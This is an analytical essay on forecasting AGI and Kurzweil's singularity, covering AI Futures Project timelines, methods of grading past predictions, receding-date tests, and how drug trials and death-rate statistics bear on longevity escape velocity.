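In early 2026, Kokotajlo could have given at least three different answers about when TED-AI would arrive, all from the same forecast. His most likely year (the mode) was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He put only a 27% probability on TED-AI arriving by the peak of his distribution, so reporting that "Kokotajlo predicts 2028" would have given a date by which he thought it probably wouldn't have arrived.

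The peak comes early because each year's chance is highest while AI companies are rapidly adding computers and researchers. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, his colleague Eli Lifland explained that this growth will have to slow in the 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress will be slower, and the remaining probability spreads over decades. The same effect explains the title of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was close to 2027 when the group began writing. By publication it had moved later, but 2027 was still one of the most likely years.

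The gap between two median dates can also differ from the median time between the events. Lifland's median was 2032 for an Automated Coder and 2035 for TED-AI, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years.

Suppose a project has two stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year. But the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the median for the whole project is eleven years, whereas adding the two medians gives two years. Real forecasts are less extreme, but they are also skewed toward long delays, so adding their medians usually underestimates the total.

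Kurzweil's 2045 event requires several steps in sequence, including working nanobots, trials that show they are safe, and adoption by the public. Adding up the typical duration estimated for each step will probably give a date that is too early.

### New publications with old dates

The table gives the date of each statement because some of these forecasts have shifted by more time than passed between updates. When *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. He later pushed it back to 2030, then brought it forward by about a year and a half in April 2026. By August it was November 2028, and the November 2026 update moved it earlier again.

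A forecast can also be older than its publication date suggests. AXRP released its interview in August 2026, but Lifland was quoting dates from before the April revision, and warned at the time that they might already be too late. Listeners that month would have heard that Kokotajlo expected AGI in 2030, while the group's own website gave a date more than a year earlier.

Larger groups have changed their forecasts too. Within five years, the average forecast on the site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five, according to a chart that Ord reproduces. In early September 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project found its median at February 2033. Whether to believe any of these forecasters depends on their records, which need a separate check. But forecasts from 2023 and late 2026 are based on different evidence, so if a table mixes them without saying when each was made,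 some of the disagreement it shows will be due only to their age.

### Trends, models, surveys and base rates

Forecasters who start from recent trends tend to get early dates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive from three trends: the length of software tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The group gives uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady pace:

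months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound, based on a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Starting from 1.04 takes 8.9 doublings and moves the date to spring 2030. Starting from 2 with a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is closer to what Anthropic's staff surveys imply, moves it to November 2027.

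All three trends gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs for each method themselves. They admit they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

The November update used more methods and reached earlier dates. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the model runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave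 dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in either source could make more than one of them wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. An acceleration near the low end would give much less reason to move the dates.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reached nearly the opposite conclusion that month from other companies' data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, based on records of how OpenAI and Google use it internally. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can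 mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not published comparable detail. Lifland's group and Naam may both be describing their evidence correctly. If so, they disagree about which company's experience is typical and whether faster research requires AI to complete long tasks alone.

Surveys include people who don't build such models, and their dates are usually later. Including them makes the results less dependent on one group's assumptions, but the framing effects in the 2023 survey suggest that many respondents may have given the matter little thought. The LEAP experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but put AGI at 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. They therefore expect a gap of roughly two decades between the two. In the AI Futures model, AI that can program helps build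 its successors, so AGI follows much sooner.

A base-rate forecast that ignores what is known about current systems and uses only how long people have tried to build AGI is more cautious still. The field dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 years without success by 2026. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, starts by treating every yearly success rate as equally likely and then updates on the failures. After n years of failure, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). For the 19 years to 2045, that gives 19 ÷ 90, or 21%, with a median of 2097. This figure is not enough on its own, because it would be the same if AI had made no progress since 1956. It does show that forecasts of an early date depend mostly on the trends rather than on how long people have been trying.

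### How two forecasters with one model disagree

Some disagreement remains even when people share a definition, a method and a publication date. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together on the same model, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In comments for the AI Futures Project, Lifland explained most of the gap by replacing Kokotajlo's inputs with his own, one at a time.

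| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder date |
|---|---|
| None | June 2028 |
| Task length doubles every 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| An Automated Coder must handle 125-year tasks instead of one-year tasks | December 2029 |

The pace of recent progress, the subject of most public arguments, accounts for only four months of the difference, while the required task length accounts for fourteen. Increasing that length from one year to 125 years takes seven more doublings. These would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each, but the model assumes that doublings become faster. The remaining half a year or so comes from judgments outside the model, including Lifland's feeling that things will take longer.

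Kokotajlo and Lifland differ on task length because they disagree about what an AI needs to do to replace programmers. Kokotajlo thinks it can be less reliable than Lifland thinks it must be, and that the jobs it has to replace are shorter. They also count time differently when many people work on one project in parallel. New benchmark scores won't settle much of this, because both men could accept the same score and still disagree about what it takes to run a software company without engineers.

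A separate input, "research taste", matters more for the period from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Research taste is the ability to choose experiments that turn out to be worth running, and Kokotajlo expects AI to improve at it faster than Lifland does. Replacing Kokotajlo's estimate with Lifland's lengthens the period from 1 year to 1.75. The earlier AXRP interview recorded a wide range for Lifland's forecast of that period: a median of two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten.

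Differences between forecasters can also be smaller than the uncertainty each of them reports. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median was four years away, with an 80% interval from one year to 25. Ord's was twelve years away, with an interval from three to 100. If we treat both distributions as roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and weight them equally, the gap between the medians accounts for only about 15% of the combined variance, and the rest comes from each man's uncertainty about his own forecast. This calculation is rough and covers only two people, who had slightly different events in mind, and Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. But it supports Ord's argument that people should hold a broad range of dates instead of committing to either short or long timelines.

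## Checking how past forecasts turned out

Some of these forecasters, and others who used similar methods, made earlier predictions whose dates have passed, but grading those predictions is difficult. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 have received scores of 94%, 86%, 42% and 30%, even though every grader worked from the same book.

### Rules to settle before grading

Before looking at outcomes, a grader should write down what the prediction means, when it has to come true and who will decide. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor did this in 2002, when they bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They negotiated detailed rules for the test so that the bet would have a clear winner.

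*How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) describes a film Kurzweil was making in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win their bet, but says his vision would still be "essentially correct", because critics like Kapor think he is wrong by centuries. A four-year delay hardly matters to someone who wants a general idea of where technology is heading, but it could ruin a company that had borrowed money because it expected success in 2029. A grader can reasonably be strict or lenient about lateness, but has to choose beforehand and apply the same standard to every forecaster.

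Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different measure, because a 60% forecast isn't right or wrong after a single outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast of something that happens scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Kurzweil rarely gives probabilities, so graders have to count how many of his predictions came true.

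### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described what the world would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In a 2010 essay, he listed 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that he and his admirers quote. In an earlier count, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses, he rated 102 of 108 predictions (94%) as correct or essentially correct.

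In a 2017 Fortune interview, Kurzweil said that 78% of his predictions had been right "exactly to the year", and named self-driving cars as a miss. Yet in his essay he had defended predictions that came true late by saying that the book specified only decades.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them independently. Nine people rated as many as they could, in random order, on a five-point scale from true to false, producing 531 ratings. Armstrong gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the volunteers not to mark down trivial predictions, but also not to give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers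 on a site called Youtopia arrived at 30% and 57%.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. His call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), offered each person 105 statements in random order, and 34 people returned 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. On five statements, all about virtual reality, every assessor chose "false". One of these was that phone calls would routinely come with three-dimensional images. The volunteers judged the predictions against the world of 2019, so Kurzweil got no credit for those about remote teaching and meetings that the pandemic seemed to make true a few months later.

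The software engineer Dan Luu gave a harsher assessment, finding only 7% of the predictions accurate in a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts. An article praising the 86% record had cited the same list.

| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 for 2009 | 86%, including 8% "essentially correct" | 2%, plus 12% partially correct |
| Nine volunteers for Armstrong | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
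| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers for Armstrong | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various years | 7% | not given |

Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for himself and the scores others gave him. If all his "essentially correct" predictions count as misses, he still scores 78%, while Armstrong's volunteers gave him 42% even after allowing two extra years. Much more depends on how each judge interpreted the predictions, and Kurzweil's interpretations probably differ from what readers in 1999 would have pictured. He had predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting MP3 players and cameras as computers. He had also predicted computers commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He counted the printer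 on the desk to get close to a dozen networked computers on and around a typical person's body.

The score also depends on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for a passage whose only bold claim had failed. A grader who requires every part of a prediction to be true will get a much lower score from the same facts. If three independent claims each have a 60% chance of being true, there is only a 22% chance that all three are. Many of Kurzweil's predictions aren't independent. Several depend on the speed of computers and would succeed or fail together, so his 147 predictions provide much less evidence than 147 independent tests would.

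None of these scores accounts for how hard the predictions were to get right. For example, the volunteers' top-rated prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. But many of the others were specific enough that random guesses would have scored far below 30%. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes Kurzweil's predictions as surprisingly good and his assessment of them as very inaccurate. Luu gave Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

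The most useful result for judging the 2045 date is that Kurzweil's accuracy fell from 42% to 24% when he looked ten years further ahead, although his predictions for 2019 were probably bolder too. Commenters on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil might be right about what will happen but a decade early, or that he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. In the first case, his 2019 predictions should mostly be true by 2029, and in the second by 2039. Kurzweil set the 2045 date in 2005, so the same errors would move the singularity to 2055 in the first case and 2085 in the second. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern, just a mixture of right, early and wrong predictions. One commenter thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology.

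### Predictions of AI since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a much wider group of forecasters, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions labelled "expert" (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been a similar distance ahead.

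Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

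When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' actual work, some groups still favored dates a middling distance away. AGI researchers put 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* kept 65 predictions after removing duplicates, survey results and some other entries. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it would succeed soon.

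AI Impacts also found that public predictions tended to be about a decade earlier than the answers similar people gave in surveys. People who expect human-level AI in 2090 have little reason to write a book about it, which probably explains part of the gap between forecasters famous for their dates and the members of a panel such as LEAP.

### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Some people also suspect that forecasters choose dates they can hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She had plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly (2007) proposed a "law" that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He named it after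 Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope.

Maes hadn't kept her data, so Kelly collected predictions of the singularity himself. Half of them fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. This is weak evidence that forecasters tend to predict dates near the end of their own lives, because assuming such a long lifespan makes more dates count, and the total doesn't show where in the lifetime they fall.

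Predictions of human-level AI don't cluster around the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22%) were within five years of the expected death. That is close to the 17% or so that would fall in a ten-year window if dates were spread evenly over sixty years. If people aimed for the end of their own lives, older forecasters would also predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

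AI Impacts points out that the law could still hold for uploading and the singularity, because those events might save the forecaster's life. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045 and in his eighties in the early 2030s, when he expects medicine to start adding a year of life expectancy per year. He fits the pattern, but one case can't show why he chose the date, and the forecast could be right even if hope influenced it.

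### Forecasts that expected too little

But more recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks to humanity, with 169 participants, including superforecasters and subject experts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

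The LEAP panel made a similar mistake in late 2025 in forecasting scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader pointed out, though, that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The panel was also divided, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

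The surprise was bigger in mathematics, where in November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used it as an example of a problem whose solution is very hard to date. They argued that progress is fairly predictable when it comes from steady work by many engineers, but not when it depends on a new insight. They took the problem's age as a sign that a solution probably wasn't close. LEAP's median forecast was later a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and each carry a million-dollar prize.

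LEAP's forecast had a Brier score of 0.16, better than a coin toss. But a 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is only about 6% a year, so the panel probably didn't expect success this soon. An older survey of AI researchers missed by far more, about forty years. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, those researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066.

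People who expected fast progress were more accurate in forecasting benchmark results, but less accurate about AI's wider effects. The website AI Digest asked its followers and others to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 participants. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

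| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
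| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave people an out-of-date starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling it would have given only $19.2 billion.

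Forecasters who expected machines to outdo people by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts is little reason to prefer one group's date for AGI. Ege Erdil, for example, can accept that scores will rise quickly and still expect full automation to take decades, because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to automation.

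The AI Futures Project, like Kurzweil, graded its own predictions. In its August 2026 update, it estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in its scenario, *AI 2027*. At that rate, something the scenario placed two years after its start would take 27 to 34 months. The group's biggest error was expecting the public to become much more concerned about AI. It also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would have consolidated the country's AI projects by then. The update left out older predictions and one for which the group had too little data. Unlike Kurzweil, the group used the result to adjust its next forecast. Kokotajlo calculated that AI would replace human programmers at the leading company in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

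### A test for receding dates

Nobody can grade a forecast for 2045 yet, but anyone can check whether the date keeps moving away. Take two forecasts of the same event by the same person or group and calculate:

r = change in the predicted year ÷ calendar years between the forecasts

If r is 0, the predicted year has not changed. If r is 1, the event is as far off as it was before. If r is above 1, the event is getting further away, and if r is negative, the predicted year has moved earlier.

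| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, singularity | 2045 (in 2005) | 2045 (in 2025) | 0 |
| Kurzweil, AI passes the Turing test | 2029 (in 2002) | 2029 (in 2024) | 0 |
| Kurzweil, medicine adds a year of life expectancy per year | about 2011 (in 2001) | 2029 (in 2016) | 1.2 |
| Kurzweil, nanobots link brains to computers | about 2030 (in 2005) | about 2035 (in 2024) | 0.3 |
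| Metaculus, AGI | about 50 years ahead | about 5 years ahead, five years later | −8 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 (in April 2025) | 2030 (in early 2026) | more than 2 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 (in April 2025) | November 2028 (in August 2026) | 0 to 0.7 |

Luu supplies the two longevity dates. The 2035 for nanobots is the middle of Kurzweil's "2030s".

A value near 1 doesn't always mean the forecaster made a mistake. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, regardless of what came before. The median date is then always about thirteen and a half years away, and a perfect forecaster would push it back a year every year. But Kurzweil says his dates come from steady, measurable trends, and a trend that stays on course should bring the event closer. His longevity date was pushed back faster than time passed, so either the trend slowed or he had misread it.

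A value of 0 also doesn't prove that a date is sound. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045 even though the price-performance of computing has fallen nine or ten years behind his curve. A forecaster who recalculated the date from current prices would have moved it later.

Predicted dates for AI as a whole used to move later. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 were for dates about equally far ahead, which implies an r near 1, although most of the predictions were less than twenty years apart. On Metaculus, the trend reversed sharply, and the predicted year moved forty years earlier in five years. It may since have moved slightly later, to 2033, though that figure may come from a differently worded question.

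Kokotajlo's two values show how much the result depends on the period chosen. Over less than a year his date seemed to be getting later quickly, but by August 2026 it was close to where it had started. The reasons for a change also matter. In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, citing faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. But Kokotajlo had also lowered his threshold for replacing programmers, from AI that could handle three-year tasks to AI that could handle one-year tasks, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

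## Judging how late genetics and longevity medicine are

Genetics had the earliest deadline of Kurzweil's three revolutions, 2020, and his essay in Tucker's feature described its full effects fairly clearly. He wrote that researchers were learning to reprogram biology to achieve "the virtual elimination of disease", a dramatic expansion of human potential, and radical life extension.

None of that had happened by 2020, or has happened since, so the prediction was wrong. Cheap DNA tests and the mRNA vaccines that arrived at the end of that year fall far short of "full effects", though a lenient grader could cite them in the prediction's favor.

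### What became cheap and what did not

Kurzweil was right about the tools. Reading a person's whole genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and well under $1,000 twenty years later, a much steeper fall than Moore's law would have produced. CRISPR, introduced as a gene-editing tool in 2012, let ordinary laboratories cut DNA at a chosen place. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

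Treatments haven't followed the same curve as sequencing. Mark Gerstein, a professor of biomedical informatics at Yale, admits in *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* that researchers have been less successful at discovering drugs than they had hoped, despite the excitement about AI. Sequencing is a measurement that a machine can repeat all day, but testing a treatment means giving it to people and waiting to see what happens.

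Gene editing has reached patients, though. In November 2023 Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment for some people with sickle-cell disease or beta thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders, and the European Union later approved it too. The treatment edits blood-forming cells so that they again produce a form of haemoglobin, according to Newsbomb, a Greek news site. In 2025 American doctors gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. He is developing well and has not needed a liver transplant, which was the alternative, according to *Oamenii ar putea trăi mult mai mult decât în prezent*, a Romanian report from Playtech.

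These treatments can transform a patient's life, but the diseases are too rare to affect a country's life expectancy. An edit that switches off PCSK9, a gene active in the liver, might raise life expectancy because it lowers cholesterol and so the risk of heart disease, which kills millions of people a year. Eli Lilly has Phase I results for one such treatment, VERVE-102. In *We Should Live Forever*, the blogger Cremieux expects this drug or something like it to let people eat what they like and still avoid most heart disease. VERVE-102 still has several years of trials ahead.

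### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, often a protein whose activity researchers think drives a disease. They find or design a molecule that changes this activity and test it in cells and animals. If it looks safe enough, they start testing it in people.

| Stage | What it tests | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 drugs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
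| Phase I | safety and dose, in a small group | 47% | 470 | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | whether it seems to work in patients | 28% | 132 | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | whether it beats a placebo or existing treatment in a larger group | 55% | 72 | 3.3 years |
| Regulator's review | whether the evidence justifies approval | 92% | 67 | 1.3 years |

The pass rates for 2014 to 2023 come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. The times are averages for 2011 to 2020 from BIO, an American trade group. Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, so about one in fifteen drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Three years earlier the figure was 7.9%, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which draws on the same data.

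Phase II has the lowest pass rate because it tests the original idea about the disease in patients. Cheap sequencing supplies more ideas, but it can't show which of them are right. Norstella attributes the falling rates partly to companies attempting harder diseases and partly to crowded markets, where a company may drop a drug that works but isn't the best. Some of the decline may even be a good sign, since companies can now use biological markers to spot a weak drug early and stop developing it.

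Trials aren't getting faster. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took 9.7 years from start to finish in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The 10-year figure is a median, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9, and that the idle time between trials grew by three months. Better management could remove some of this delay. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years including laboratory work, which *Some Aspects and Convergence of Human and Veterinary Drug Repositioning* describes as barely changed in two decades.

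A forecaster also has to allow for failures. If each candidate has a 6.7% chance of approval, it takes ten independent candidates to reach even odds that at least one is approved. The delay matters to the 2045 merger even if nobody lives longer, because regulators would presumably require human trials before letting a company put nanobots into healthy brains.

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a progressive scarring of the lungs), is a useful test of whether AI has changed any of this. AI systems at Insilico Medicine picked its target, a protein called TNIK that nobody had linked to fibrosis, and helped design the molecule. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, those who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe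 out 20.3 millilitres less.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III patient on September 9, 2026. The trial is meant to treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030. Human testing began around the start of 2022, so the process would take about eight years in total, somewhat shorter than the median. At average rates, a drug that has reached Phase III has about an even chance of approval (55% × 92%).

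The evidence on AI-assisted drugs as a group is mixed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that 75% of such programmes at small companies passed Phase I over the latest three years. They did no better than their peers in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to judge. Replacing the table's 47% with 75% raises the overall chance of success from 6.7% to 10.6%. That increase would be worth a great deal of money, but the sample is small, and 75% is roughly the rate at which the whole industry passed Phase I in 2006–2008.

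### Eroom's law

In 2012, drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues used the name "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards) for the finding that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 it had fallen roughly 80-fold, according to *Precision Medicine Through Network Language*.

A 2020 follow-up co-written by Scannell found that the decline in drugs per dollar had stopped around 2010 and that output had since risen somewhat. People still quote the 80-fold figure as if it were current. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, gives it without an end date. If the halving had continued for another fifteen years, a dollar would now buy only a third as many drugs as in 2010. *Cancer medicines* dates the reversal to the 1990s, when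 companies began aiming cancer drugs at particular molecular faults. That is hard to reconcile with a decline that lasted until 2010, though it may be true of cancer drugs alone.

So the steady decline the law describes has probably ended, but no improvement like Moore's law has replaced it. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute expects an average of 70 to 80 a year for the next five years, which would keep the number roughly flat.

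Eroom's law also measures new drugs per dollar, and a drug that costs twice as much to develop needn't take twice as long, so the 80-fold fall can't be converted into a delay in years. The fall is better evidence against Kurzweil's general argument that each generation of tools speeds up the next. Drug researchers got much better tools every decade for sixty years but produced fewer new drugs per dollar, as Allen and Greaves's complexity brake would predict.

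### What longevity escape velocity requires

Kurzweil's other dated promise in this field is longevity escape velocity. Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who thinks medicine can repair the damage of ageing, applied the phrase to life extension in *Escape Velocity* (2004). Kurzweil said at a festival in 2024 that by 2029 diligent people would get back a full year of life for each year they lived, but by mid-2026 he had moved the date to around 2032, as Ynetnews reported. He had also claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to rejuvenate him to a biological age of forty by 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter in a book on such forecasts, notes that this doesn't seem to have worked.

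The usual statistics show a far slower pace. US life expectancy at birth rose about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, to 79, or 0.17 years per calendar year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the LEAP panel's forecasts for the next 77 years, made in the summer of 2026. The median expert expects life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

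| Life expectancy at birth | Years gained per calendar year |
|---|---|
| US, 2023–2100, slow AI progress (LEAP) | 0.08 |
| US, 1946–2023 | 0.17 |
| US, 2023–2100, rapid AI progress (LEAP) | 0.21 |
| Eight long-lived countries and Hong Kong, 1990–2019 | 0.22 |
| Olshansky's threshold for "radical life extension" | 0.3 |
| Escape velocity, if death rates fall equally at all ages | about 1 |

Escape velocity, however, concerns remaining life expectancy, the number of years a person of a given age can still expect to live. Preventing infant deaths can greatly raise life expectancy at birth without changing remaining life expectancy at sixty.

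A 60-year-old American man can expect to live another 21.79 years, and at 61 another 21.04, according to US Social Security Administration figures quoted in 24 Kanal's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a Ukrainian report. He loses 0.75 years of expectancy over the year, rather than a full year, because he has survived a year in which he might have died. A woman of the same age loses 0.83. To reach escape velocity, medicine has to make up that loss every year. Even if the whole American gain in life expectancy since 1946 had gone to people over sixty, it would have covered only about a quarter of the yearly loss.

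It is also possible to work out how fast death rates would have to fall. Among adults, the risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. Suppose that medicine halves the death rate at every age every h years. Then:

death rate at age x in year t = A × 2^(x/8) × 2^(−t/h)

where A sets the starting level. A person gets one year older each calendar year, so x and t rise together, and the two effects cancel when h = 8. Death rates from all causes combined would have to halve every eight years, a fall of more than 8% a year. By the same formula, a gain of 0.17 years per year corresponds to death rates falling by about 1.5% a year.

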